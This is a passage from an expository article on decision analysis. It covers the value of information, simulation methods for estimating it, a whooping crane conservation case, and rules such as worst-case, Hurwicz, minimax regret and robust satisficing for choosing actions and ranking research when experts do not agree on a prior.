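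These results are good evidence that the loss, when known, should guide the choice of data. They don't cover a choice among a few separate actions, such as carrying on, installing and restricting, because the exact formula applies only when the best action is some kind of average. That limit hardly matters for a table as small as the hazard example, where anyone can do the calculation directly. Information gain remains a reasonable choice when many people will use the data for decisions that nobody can list yet.

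### Why the order of studies matters

The value of a study also depends on which other studies the decision maker commissions. With the original losses, answering both the hazard and safeguard questions is worth 24.5, less than the 29 obtained by adding their separate values. With the cheap safeguard, answering both is worth 13.4, more than the sum of 6.8.

If she can see the first result before ordering the second study, she can skip the second when it is no longer worth its price. The table shows the net value of five plans, assuming that each study answers its question with certainty and that both results arrive before she has to act.

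| Plan | Original losses, each study costs 6 | Cheap safeguard, each study costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard study only | 14 | −3 |
| Safeguard study only | 3 | −0.2 |
| Both at once | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Hazard first, then safeguard if worthwhile | 15.5 | 5.9 |
| Safeguard first, then hazard if worthwhile | 12.5 | 5.8 |

With the original losses, committing in advance to the safeguard study as well as the hazard study is a mistake, because the safeguard study adds 4.5 and costs 6. It is still a good follow-up if the hazard turns out to be real, since it is then worth 9. Starting with the safeguard study is worse because she will want the hazard study whatever the result.

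With the cheap safeguard, a funder who required each study to be worth its cost on its own would reject both studies, even though doing them in sequence has a net value of 5.9. Ranking them by their separate values can also produce the wrong order. If each study cost 3, only the safeguard study would be worth buying on its own, but starting with the hazard study would still be slightly better, at 8.9 compared with 8.6.

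Choosing observations one at a time works well if each new observation helps less the more observations there already are. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the one-at-a-time method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible value for a given number of observations. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information for decisions lacks this property, even in simple models, because it can take several observations to change a decision. For example, two independent hazard tests that are each right 60% of the time are worth nothing separately but 2.4 together, because two negative results lower $p$ to 0.31, which is low enough to change the decision.

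*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that information gain does have the property under fairly weak independence conditions. This makes information gain much easier to optimise, but the guarantee applies to the information gained, which may not reduce the loss.

An analyst can value every combination of questions when the list is short, but ten questions already have 1,023 combinations, even ignoring order. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, instead train a neural network on simulated sequences of observations to choose what to observe next. The network did substantially better than one-step-at-a-time selection using the same underlying model. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from planning ahead, because the training method rewards each choice for its immediate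 improvement and only approximates the value of the whole sequence.

### Estimating the value by simulation

The hazard test has two possible results, so the five steps fit on one page. A clinical trial with hundreds of patients has too many possible results to list, so analysts have to sample them. The most direct method is nested simulation. The analyst draws a state from the prior, simulates a study in that state and updates the beliefs on the simulated data. She then draws many new states from the updated beliefs to find the best action, and repeats all of this for thousands of simulated studies. With 1,000 studies and 1,000 states for each, the decision model runs a million times.

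Nested simulation also tends to overstate a study's value. When the analyst uses only a few draws to compare actions, the estimated loss of an action will often be too low, and choosing the action with the lowest estimate favors these errors. The 60% hazard test is worth nothing, but it will appear to be worth 3.4 on average if an analyst compares only carrying on and restricting, and estimates the loss of carrying on from ten draws per test result. With 1,000 draws per result, it will still appear to be worth about 0.3.

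Simulating more studies does not remove this bias, so the number of draws within each study has to grow as well. Halving the error of an ordinary simulation takes about four times as many draws. For nested simulation, the bounds in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) imply eight times as many in favourable cases and sixteen times as many in others. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) also concludes that standard nested simulation cannot match the ordinary rate. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) describes a method that avoids much of this computation by combining many rough estimates, each from a few inner draws, with a smaller number of corrections, each from many.

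Regression avoids the inner simulation. The analyst simulates many states and, for each one, simulates one study and records the loss of every action. For a yes-or-no test, she could average the losses separately for positive and negative results. When the result is a number, she fits a curve for each action that predicts its loss from the result. She uses these predictions as the updated expected losses and chooses the action with the lowest one for each simulated result. The model only has to run once per state.

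Heath and colleagues compared nested simulation with four faster methods on three health economic models. The times below are in minutes.

| Method | Chemotherapy side effects | Chronic pain | Colorectal cancer screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation | 60,480 | 223,200 | not attempted |
| Regression on a summary of the data | 6.5 | 12 | 27 |
| Reweighting earlier simulations | 4.5 | 86 | 91 |
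| Gaussian approximation | 7.5 | 22 | 7 |
| Small nested simulation, then rescaling | 1.5 | 2.5 | 492 |

The nested method takes 155 days of processor time for the chronic pain case. All four faster methods came close to the nested estimate in the first two cases. The third case had no nested estimate, so agreement among the methods there does not prove that they were right. Developers of several of the methods took part in the comparison, and they may apply them better than most analysts would.

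The methods can fail for different reasons. Regression gave incorrect values for chronic pain when the analysts summarised the simulated data by their mean and variance, but it worked when they used a summary that kept all the relevant information. With six unknowns in the chemotherapy trial, they struggled to find a curve that fitted well. Reweighting failed for a cancer study with 1,500 participants because the data were nearly impossible under almost every simulated state. Even a small error can matter, because analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients before comparing it with the cost of a trial.

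Another difficulty is that when few simulated results would change the decision, say one in a thousand, the estimate depends on a handful of cases. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) sample such results more often and give each a smaller weight, a technique called importance sampling. They also combine two equivalent formulas for the value of information, one that averages the savings and one that subtracts the average remaining cost, so that the formulas' sampling errors partly cancel. No single technique was best in all three test cases, but suitable combinations consistently improved efficiency. The researchers assume that the expected cost of each action after a given result can be calculated almost exactly, so their analysis does not deal with the bias from too few inner draws.

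### Which hypothesis about whooping cranes to test

Conservation biologists have used the value of information to decide which explanation of a problem to test. From 2001, a reintroduction programme released captive-bred whooping cranes, an endangered species, in the eastern United States. The adults survived well, but of the 41 nests with eggs they had made by spring 2009, only three hatched chicks, and only one chick lived long enough to fly. Most failures happened because the parents abandoned the nest.

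Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, ran a workshop for the manager of the Wisconsin refuge where the birds nested. The experts listed 34 possible explanations and kept the top eight. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight according to how strongly they believed each one. Ten experts predicted how seven management strategies would perform under each explanation. The analysts combined four objectives into a score between 0 and 1, with breeding success counting for about 60%.

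Restoring meadows to provide more food had the highest expected score, 0.590. If the manager had known the right explanation before choosing, the expected score would have been 0.707, so the EVPI was 0.117. The analysts then calculated the value of confirming or ruling out each explanation separately. The gains in the table follow from their published scores.

| Explanation | Weight | Best strategy if true | Gain over restoring meadows | Share of EVPI |
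|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off nests | 29.1% | Stop salvaging eggs | 0.216 | 54% |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0 | under 1% |
| Rearing by costumed humans | 11.9% | Minimise disturbance | 0.056 | 6% |
| Human disturbance | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.377 | 32% |
| Birds too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | 0 | under 1% |
| Too little food on the refuge and elsewhere | 6.6% | Restore meadows | 0 | under 1% |
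| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | 0 | under 1% |
| Biologists salvage eggs too readily | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.226 | 8% |

The food shortage on the refuge was the second most likely explanation, but testing it was worth almost nothing because restoring meadows was the best strategy either way. Human disturbance was less than half as likely, but testing it accounted for about a third of the total value.

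The values of the separate tests add up to the EVPI, which is unusual. The analysis assumes that only one explanation is true, and meadow restoration remains the best choice if any single explanation is ruled out. Each test therefore has value only when it confirms the explanation it tests, and because only one explanation can be true, no saving is counted twice.

Runge and colleagues also calculated an EVSI for trying each strategy and observing the outcome. If the error in measuring the score had a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, killing flies would be the most informative strategy, with an EVSI of more than 60% of the EVPI. With larger errors, stopping egg salvage would be more informative. Restoring meadows, the best strategy on current knowledge, would reveal little at any level of error.

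The top of the ranking is less secure than it looks from the percentages. The experts' average predictions favoured no longer removing eggs from nests that looked abandoned if black flies were the cause, even though killing the flies would seem the obvious remedy. Runge and colleagues suggested that the experts might have been tired or have misunderstood the question. If the prediction about egg removal were wrong and killing flies were the best response, the gain from confirming the black fly explanation would fall from 0.216 to 0.052. Testing it would then be worth 0.015, well below the 0.038 for testing human disturbance.

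The analysis also left out the cost of research and used only the experts' average predictions, without accounting for how confident the experts were. Runge and colleagues thought the EVPI could be too high if the true cause was a mixture of the eight explanations, and too low if it was something far outside the list.

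## Choosing an action without an agreed prior

The analysts in the whooping crane study averaged the experts' predictions into one set. An average is harder to defend when experts reject each other's methods, or when each party to a decision trusts a different expert. The decision maker then has a set of priors and needs a rule for using it to choose an action.

Suppose in the hazard example the evidence allows any $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, while everyone accepts $q = 0.6$ and the original losses. The expected losses are $100p$ for carrying on, $25 + 40p$ for installing the safeguard and 40 for restricting. Carrying on is best when $p$ is below 0.4, and restricting is best above that. Installing is not best under any single $p$, because it beats restricting only when $p$ is below 0.375 and beats carrying on only when $p$ is above about 0.417.

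| Action | Expected loss at $p = 0.1$ | Expected loss at $p = 0.9$ | Largest regret | Share of the range with expected loss under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 90 | 50 | 31% |
| Install | 29 | 61 | 21 | 19% |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0% |

If the decision maker wants the smallest worst-case expected loss, she restricts. If she wants the smallest maximum regret, she installs the safeguard. If she wants an expected loss under 35 over as much of the range as possible, she carries on. The evidence and the losses are the same in all three cases, so her action depends only on which rule she chooses.

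### Actions that the evidence leaves open

The most permissive rules only exclude actions. E-admissibility permits an action $a$ if it is best under at least one prior $P$ in the set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\text{for some } P \in \mathcal{P},\quad E_P[L(a,s)] \le E_P[L(b,s)] \text{ for every action } b$$

Maximality permits $a$ unless some other action is better under every prior:

$$\text{for every action } b,\quad E_P[L(a,s)] \le E_P[L(b,s)] \text{ for some } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

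E-admissibility permits an action $a$ only if there is a single prior under which $a$ is at least as good as every alternative. Maximality also permits $a$ if it is at least as good as each alternative under some prior, even if that prior differs between alternatives. In the hazard example, E-admissibility permits carrying on and restricting, while maximality also permits installing, because no other action is better than installing under every prior in the range.

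Both rules are appealing because they assume nothing beyond the evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that the rules give individual priors too much influence. They compare the set of priors to a committee whose members each hold one distribution. A single member can make an action permissible even if the others expect it to be disastrous. Carrying on is permissible here because it is best at $p = 0.1$, although its expected loss at $p = 0.9$ is 90.

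A defender can reply that the rules are only meant to identify irrational choices, and that the evidence may not support saying more. But the decision maker still has to choose. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a way to combine the two aims. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in a set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the same set is at least as high as the alternative's. In the hazard example, the objective standard doesn't rank any two actions, because each pair changes order somewhere in the range, so she would have to compare their lowest expected utilities.

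### The worst-case expected loss rule

The worst-case expected loss rule, also called Gamma-maximin, tells her to choose the action that solves

$$\min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[L(a,s)]$$

The worst-case expected losses are 90, 61 and 40, so she restricts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the standard justification for ranking options by their worst-case expected utility. Two lottery tickets illustrate it, one paying 100 if the hazard is real and the other paying 100 if it is not. If the probability $p$ that the hazard is real could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, each ticket has a worst-case expected payout of 10. Tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket to cash has an expected payout of 50 whatever $p$ is, so a cautious person may prefer the coin toss to either ticket. Ordinary expected utility theory does not allow this preference,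 because its independence axiom implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom so that it covers only mixtures with a constant outcome, which cannot hedge against anything. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means roughly that hedging never hurts. From these and the usual assumptions, such as transitivity and completeness, they prove that a person's choices follow the worst-case rule for some convex set of priors. This set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

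The theorem shows that the rule is a coherent way to choose, but the set of priors comes from the person's preferences and may differ from the range of probabilities that the experts consider defensible. Someone who accepts all the axioms could still choose as if $p$ lay between 0.3 and 0.6.

The rule is less pessimistic than judging each action by its worst state. If the loss from restricting were 70 instead of 40, the worst-case expected losses would be 90, 61 and 70, so she would install the safeguard. The largest possible losses would be 100, 125 and 70, so someone who looked only at those would restrict.

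Even so, only the least favourable prior counts for each action. Suppose the evidence narrows $p$ to between 0.1 and 0.41. Carrying on now has a worst-case expected loss of 41, so she still restricts. Restricting lowers her expected loss by 1 if $p$ is 0.41 but raises it by 30 if $p$ is 0.1, and carrying on is better across about 97% of the range. Defenders can answer that a prior belongs in the set only if it is defensible, so anyone who thinks 0.41 too far-fetched should remove it. That answer is consistent, but it makes the decision depend on exactly where the set ends, which is often where evidence helps least.

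*Partially Identified Ambiguity* explains that, under this rule, the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss before the data arrive may also recommend an action that no longer has the smallest worst-case expected loss afterwards. The paper treats the plan made in advance as the benchmark, because deciding again after each result can bring in beliefs from outside the original set.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

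The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking the best case into account as well. Applied to a set of priors, his rule is

$$\min_a \left[\alpha \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[L(a,s)] + (1-\alpha)\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[L(a,s)]\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. At $\alpha = 1$, this is the worst-case rule. In the hazard example, the decision maker carries on if $\alpha$ is below 0.375 and restricts if it is above. She never installs.

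Mogensen and Thorstad object that the Hurwicz rule depends only on the extremes. They describe two tax policies that do about equally well if markets behave as textbooks assume and about equally badly if markets fail severely. One of them also does well if markets fail moderately, which seems a good reason to prefer it. This advantage doesn't affect how the rule ranks the policies, and a tiny difference at one of the extremes could put the other policy first. The same objection applies to the worst-case rule.

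Another difficulty is how to choose $\alpha$. It is usually taken to express a person's attitude to uncertainty, so two people with the same evidence may reasonably choose different values. In the hazard example, however, no action has a lower expected loss at a higher $p$, so the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with $p = 0.1 + 0.8\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore amounts to choosing a probability, even for someone who declined to name one. The equivalence does not hold when different actions have their worst cases under different priors.

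### Minimax regret

The worst-case rule takes no account of what caution costs if the danger turns out to be small. If $p$ is really 0.1, restricting has an expected loss 30 higher than carrying on. Minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, counts both kinds of mistake:

$$\min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[E_P[L(a,s)] - \min_b E_P[L(b,s)]\right]$$

The regret from installing is 19 at $p = 0.1$ and 21 at $p = 0.9$, and it is smaller in between. Carrying on can lead to a regret of 50 and restricting to one of 30, so she installs, although nobody who knew $p$ would do so. The economist Charles Manski has argued for the rule in choosing medical treatments and public policies when data only partly reveal their effects. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, recommend regret measures for a city whose planners worry about building expensive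 water supplies it will not need.

The classic objection is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third that nobody takes. Suppose the law forbids carrying on. The decision maker was not going to carry on anyway, but the regrets change because installing is now the best available action at low $p$. The largest regret from restricting falls from 30 to 11, while that from installing is still 21, so she switches to restricting. One can reply that the size of a mistake depends on what else one could have done, and that nobody can blame her for failing to do what the law forbids. This is a reasonable defence of regret as a measure of blame. It is less convincing as a guide to which action will do the most good, because the ban changes neither the loss from installing nor the loss from restricting.

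The choice of action also depends on what regret is measured against. Here, each action is compared with the best action for someone who knew $p$, whereas Savage's version compares it with the best action in each state. With Savage's version, the largest regrets are 75 for carrying on, 85 for installing and 40 for restricting, which favours restricting. Installing does badly because someone who knew the safeguard would fail would not install it.

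If the decision maker can mix actions, she can do better than installing the safeguard. If she carries on with probability 37.5% and restricts with probability 62.5%, her largest regret is 18.75, because $0.625 \times 30$ at one end of the range equals $0.375 \times 50$ at the other. If she is responsible for eight similar sites, she can get the same average without drawing lots by carrying on at three and restricting at five. The mixture's expected loss, $25 + 37.5p$, is lower than the $25 + 40p$ from installing at every $p$ in the range. The safeguard is therefore a good compromise only for someone who must treat every site the same way and will not leave the choice to chance.

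### Counting the cases in which a plan is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisfice* to mean looking for an option that meets a requirement instead of the best possible one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that trying to maximize utility may be self-deceptive when uncertainty is severe. They propose asking what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, Robust Decision Making has much the same aim.

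For a set of priors, the rule is to choose the action with the largest

$$\text{share of } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ for which } E_P[L(a,s)] < t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. With $t = 35$, carrying on is good enough when $p$ is below 0.35, which is 31% of the range. Installing is good enough when $p$ is below 0.25, or 19% of the range, and restricting never is.

Some decisions have a natural threshold. McPhail and colleagues give the examples of a city whose water supply must meet demand and a stream restoration project with a fixed budget. In other cases the threshold is a matter of judgement, and the choice can be very sensitive to it. With a threshold of 39 the decision maker still carries on, but with a threshold of 41 she restricts, because restricting is then good enough over the whole range. The rule also ignores how far a plan misses the threshold, so expected losses of 90 and 36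 count the same if both exceed it.

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making often set a threshold for regret instead. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret has to be. If the decision maker accepts regret of up to 20, installing is acceptable over 97% of the range, compared with 87.5% for restricting and 62.5% for carrying on. If she accepts regret of only up to 10, restricting is acceptable over the largest share of the range.

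Counting shares of a range also implicitly assumes a probability distribution. If carrying on is good enough in 31% of the range, it has a 31% chance of being good enough when every value of $p$ is equally likely. Someone who believed that every value was equally likely would have an average $p$ of 0.5 and would restrict if she wanted to minimize her expected loss. The satisficing rule combines the same uniform prior with a cruder loss, which is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

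The uniform prior also depends on the scale used to measure risk. People who compare risks by orders of magnitude may treat the step from 0.1 to 0.3 as equal to the step from 0.3 to 0.9, since each multiplies the risk by three. The table shows the share of the range where each action's regret is at most 10.

| Action | Equal steps in $p$ | Equal ratios of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50% | 73% |
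| Install | 47% | 42% |
| Restrict | 75% | 50% |

Whether restricting or carrying on ranks higher depends on the scale, even though the evidence, losses and threshold are the same on both. Analysts face the same issue in a computer study when they decide how to sample the futures.

Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory uses a distance instead of a count. It measures how far the world can depart from a best estimate before a plan stops being good enough. With a best estimate of $p = 0.2$ and a threshold of 35, carrying on stays good enough if the estimate is off by up to 0.15, and installing stays good enough if it is off by up to 0.05. McPhail and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for deep uncertainty, because it tests a plan only around one expected future, and the parties may not agree on which future to expect.

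### How often robustness measures disagree

The hazard example was designed to make the rules disagree. McPhail and colleagues examined how often they disagree about realistic plans. They used 72 ways of expanding Adelaide's water supply, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river. The original studies had simulated the Adelaide plans in 125 futures, the Lake Como plans in 28, and the Waas plans in 3,000. McPhail and colleagues compared ten robustness measures two at a time, calculating the percentage of pairs of plans that both measures ranked in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half the pairs.

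| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Worst case and plain average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and plain average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Largest regret and Hurwicz | 93% | 98% | 89% | 100% | 87% |
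| Largest regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
| Plain average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

The plain average gives every future the same weight. It agrees with the largest regret at least 89% of the time in every case, which is reassuring for planners who cannot decide between the two. The worst-case measure agrees well with both except in Adelaide, where many plans had zero reliability in their worst future. It ranked these plans as equal, and much of the disagreement comes from those ties.

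The lowest agreement figures involve measures of the spread of a plan's performance. Peakedness describes the shape of the distribution, and the undesirable deviations measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median. A plan that performs equally badly in every future has no such deviations, so it can look robust by this measure while having a large regret. This helps explain why agreement with the measure of largest regret can be as low as 6%.

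How much the measures disagree also depends on the plans. For flood damage on the Waas, any two of the seven measures that did not rely on peakedness, skewness or undesirable deviations agreed at least 95% of the time. If one plan does better than another in every future, the worst case, the largest regret and the average will all favour it. The choice of measure matters when each plan is better in some futures, as in the hazard example.

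The ten measures did not include a satisficing one. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) tested two satisficing and two regret measures on water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. They found that methodological choices, including the definition of robustness, led to substantially different plans. McPhail and colleagues report that the two regret measures tended to agree, but that the choice among all four could significantly affect the decision. Herman and colleagues recommend a satisficing measure that combines several performance requirements, and they advise analysts to draw up those requirements carefully with the people affected.

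Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five robustness measures on a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. They advise analysts to use several measures, especially ones that report average performance and its spread separately. This can reveal a conflict that a single score would hide, but the decision maker then has to resolve it.

### The case for robust satisficing

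Supporters of Robust Decision Making sometimes say that its value must be shown in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet observe the long-run results of recent plans. Existing studies examine how people use the tools and what they think of them. Good evidence shows that traditional methods have failed under deep uncertainty, but not that robust satisficing works better than other alternatives. They argue that, for now, the appeal of robust satisficing has to come from intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

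The main intuition is that it seems unwise to choose the best action for one guess if it could be terrible under other guesses that are just as defensible. Mogensen and Thorstad take this seriously, but they notice that it supports robustness rather than satisficing. A rule can be robust and still look for the best. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the action that is optimal under the largest share of probability assignments. In the hazard example that is restricting, which is best over 62.5% of the range. (McPhail and colleagues use the name "Starr's domain criterion" for a satisficing rule, so the term can be confusing.)

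Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that voting theory may help explain why satisficing would be preferable. In approval voting, voters can approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If each defensible prior is a voter, Starr's rule resembles an election in which voters can name only their favourite, while satisficing resembles approval voting. In the hazard example, installing the safeguard gets no votes if voters can name only their favourite, but 97% of voters approve it if they approve every action with a regret of at most 20. Choosing the safeguard makes sense for a group that has to act together, since almost every member would find it close to the best option.

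The analogy is weaker as an answer to the problem of the hidden prior. An election has a definite list of voters and moral reasons to count them equally, but a range of probabilities has no such list, and the choice of scale affects how many "voters" are on each side. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to the method's origins. Starr gave equal weight to every probability assignment, and an influential 1972 paper on robustness in planning noted that its measure was equivalent to treating all final outcomes as equally likely. This is awkward for supporters of robust methods, who usually distrust single probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may be answerable. One possible answer is that the count measures how widely acceptable an action is, not how likely it is to succeed. That answer works best when the priors belong to actual people or institutions, which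 can be counted.

### A prior over priors

If counting already requires weights, a Bayesian will say that the decision maker should choose them openly. She can weight each $p$ in the range by how plausible she finds it, and then average. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not determine all the probabilities, but says to use expected value anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values".

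Expected losses in the hazard decision are linear in $p$, so only the average $p$ under her weights matters for what she does today. If it is below 0.4 she carries on, and if it is above 0.4 she restricts. The spread of her weights matters only for what she could learn. No set of weights would lead her to install, because installing is not best under any $p$ in the range. Minimax regret therefore selects an action that every expert would reject and that no average of the experts' priors would support.

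People who disagree about $p$ will probably disagree about the weights too. One party may put the average at 0.3 and another at 0.5, which leaves them still in disagreement. But the Bayesian can reply that rules for sets of priors also depend on judgement. If the bottom of the range is raised from 0.1 to 0.2, the largest regret from restricting falls to 20, and minimax regret favours restricting instead of installing. Experts who cannot agree on one number may not agree on the two ends of a range either. In this case a Bayesian needs to know only whether the average is above 0.4, which may be an easier question.

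Helgeson also lists several compromise theories, which attach second-order weights to a set of priors. In one version, the decision maker averages over the priors but penalizes high expected losses more than proportionally. Suppose she thinks $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.65. A standard Bayesian would use the average, 0.375, and carry on, with an expected loss of 37.5. If she instead squares the expected loss under each $p$ before averaging, carrying on scores about 1,658, installing 1,640 and restricting 1,600, so she restricts. This method lets her be cautious without basing her choice entirely on the most extreme prior, but she has to justify both the weights and the penalty.

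## Ranking research without an agreed prior

A decision maker with a set of priors can use one of these rules to pick an action, but she still has to decide what to study first. The formulas for the value of information all take a single prior, so a set of priors produces many different answers. In the single-author preprint *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) distinguishes two quantities that an analyst could report instead.

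One measure is the range of a study's ordinary value across the set of priors. The analyst calculates the value under each prior, as if everyone had agreed on that prior, and reports the lowest and highest results. A funder can use this range to check whether a verdict on the study depends on the choice of prior.

The other is the value of the study to someone who follows a stated rule for acting on a set of priors. For the worst-case expected loss rule, this rule-based value is

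$$\min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[L(a,s)] - \min_\delta \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[L(\delta(y),s)]$$

where $\delta$ is a plan that specifies an action for every possible result $y$. Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also give each plan a score, so an analyst can put them into the same formula. E-admissibility and maximality only list the permitted actions, so they do not give a value without some further convention.

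### The hazard and safeguard questions over a range of priors

In the hazard example, suppose again that $p$ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, while everyone accepts $q = 0.6$ and the original losses. The decision maker's expected loss is currently $100p$ from carrying on or 40 from restricting, whichever is smaller. Settling the hazard question would reduce the expected loss to $40p$, so settling it is worth $60p$ for $p$ up to 0.4 and $40(1-p)$ above that.

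The safeguard question is worth nothing up to $p = 0.25$, because she would carry on even if she knew that the safeguard worked. Its value then rises as $60p - 15$ to 9 at $p = 0.4$ and stays at 9 for higher $p$.

| $p$ | Hazard question | Safeguard question | Both questions (EVPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 9 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 24.5 |
| 0.775 | 9 | 9 | 16.0 |
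| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 12.1 |

The hazard question is worth between 4 and 24, and the safeguard question between 0 and 9. One question can be worth more than the other under every prior even when their ranges overlap. For example, if the evidence ruled out any $p$ above 0.7, the ranges would be 6 to 24 and 0 to 9, which still overlap, but the hazard question would be worth more under every prior. An analyst should therefore calculate the difference in value between the two studies under each prior in the set and look at how it varies.

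Here the difference changes sign only at $p = 0.775$, so people who disagree about $p$ can still agree on what to study first if their estimates all fall on the same side of that value. Someone who believes $p$ is 0.2 would carry on and someone who believes it is 0.7 would restrict, but both would study the hazard question first.

Someone who follows the worst-case rule would study the safeguard first. Without research, she restricts and loses 40. If she settles the hazard question, her worst-case expected loss is 36, which occurs at $p = 0.9$, so the answer is worth 4. If she settles the safeguard question, she installs the safeguard if it works and restricts if it doesn't. Her expected loss is then 31 whatever $p$ is, so that answer is worth 9. In this example, following the rule means valuing research as if $p$ were 0.9. At that prior, studying the hazard would probably confirm that it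 is real, which would not change what she does.

Minimax regret ranks the hazard question first. Suppose she measures regret against a benchmark, the expected loss from the best single action for someone who knew $p$ but had no study results. Before either study, her best action is to install the safeguard, which has a largest regret of 21. With the hazard question settled, her expected loss of $40p$ is at least 4 below the benchmark at every $p$ in the range. Her largest regret therefore falls from 21 to −4, so the answer is worth 25. With the safeguard question settled, her best plan is to install the safeguard if it works and carry on without it otherwise. This plan has a largest regret of 11, so the answer is worth 10.

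An agency's choice of decision rule thus determines how it ranks research as well as how it acts. An agency that adopted the worst-case rule to protect the public would also, perhaps unintentionally, give low priority to research on whether the danger exists.

### Why a rule-based value can lie outside the range

Under minimax regret, the two questions are worth 25 and 10, but their ordinary values are at most 24 and 9 under any prior in the set. Iskandar finds the same kind of excess for the worst-case rule. His example has two options and two possible states. Each option yields 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, and the set of priors contains every probability $x$ of the first state from 0 to 1.

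Under a single prior, the better option has an expected payoff of $|2x - 1|$. Knowing the state guarantees a payoff of 1, so the EVPI is $1 - |2x - 1|$, which ranges from 0 when either state is certain to 1 when they are equally likely. Under the worst-case rule, each option has a worst-case expected payoff of −1. Knowing the state still guarantees 1, so the information is worth 2.

The excess arises because the rule evaluates the two options under different priors. One option does worst when $x$ is 0 and the other when $x$ is 1, but at any single $x$ at least one of them has an expected payoff of at least 0.

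Randomising removes the excess. If the decision maker tosses a fair coin to choose between the options, her expected payoff is 0 whatever $x$ is, and the value of knowing the state falls from 2 to 1. By the minimax theorem, the highest expected payoff she can guarantee by mixing actions equals the expected payoff of the best action under the least favourable prior. The expected payoff with perfect information under that prior is at least as high as its worst case over the whole set, so the ordinary EVPI under that prior is at least as large as the rule-based value. The rule-based value therefore cannot exceed the top of the range of ordinary values. Randomising does not change the ordinary values, because under one prior a mixture is never better than the best action in it.

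In the hazard example with minimax regret, mixing actions reduces the value of the hazard question from 25 to 22.75 and that of the safeguard question from 10 to 9. Both values then fall back within their ordinary ranges. Iskandar leaves randomised actions out of his main analysis because health services often cannot randomise between treatment strategies. But a decision maker with many similar sites could split them between actions, so she should include such mixtures among her options before valuing any research.

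Iskandar also proves that, under the worst-case rule, the value of perfect information is never below the bottom of the ordinary range. But this value and the highest ordinary value are separate calculations, and finding one does not give analysts the other.

A rule-based value also depends on when the decision maker considers the worst case. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives the example of an official who must approve or reject a policy. In the population that researchers can study, the policy's effect is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. In the population the policy is for, the effect may be up to 1 higher or lower, but its average is zero under every prior in the set. Always approving therefore has an expected loss of 0, the same as rejecting.

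Suppose a study gets the sign of an effect right 80% of the time. If the official picks the least favourable prior after each result, she will assume large effects after bad news and small effects after good news. Always approving then appears to have an average loss of 0.6, although no single prior in the set supports both assumptions. The formula at the start of this section avoids this problem because it evaluates a whole plan under one prior at a time.

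### Finding the lowest and highest values

A set of priors may contain infinitely many distributions, so an analyst cannot value a study under each one. For perfect information, she doesn't need to. Let $R(a,s)$ be the loss from action $a$ in state $s$ minus the loss from the best action in that state. Then the formula for the EVPI becomes

$$\text{EVPI}(P) = \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,R(a,s)$$

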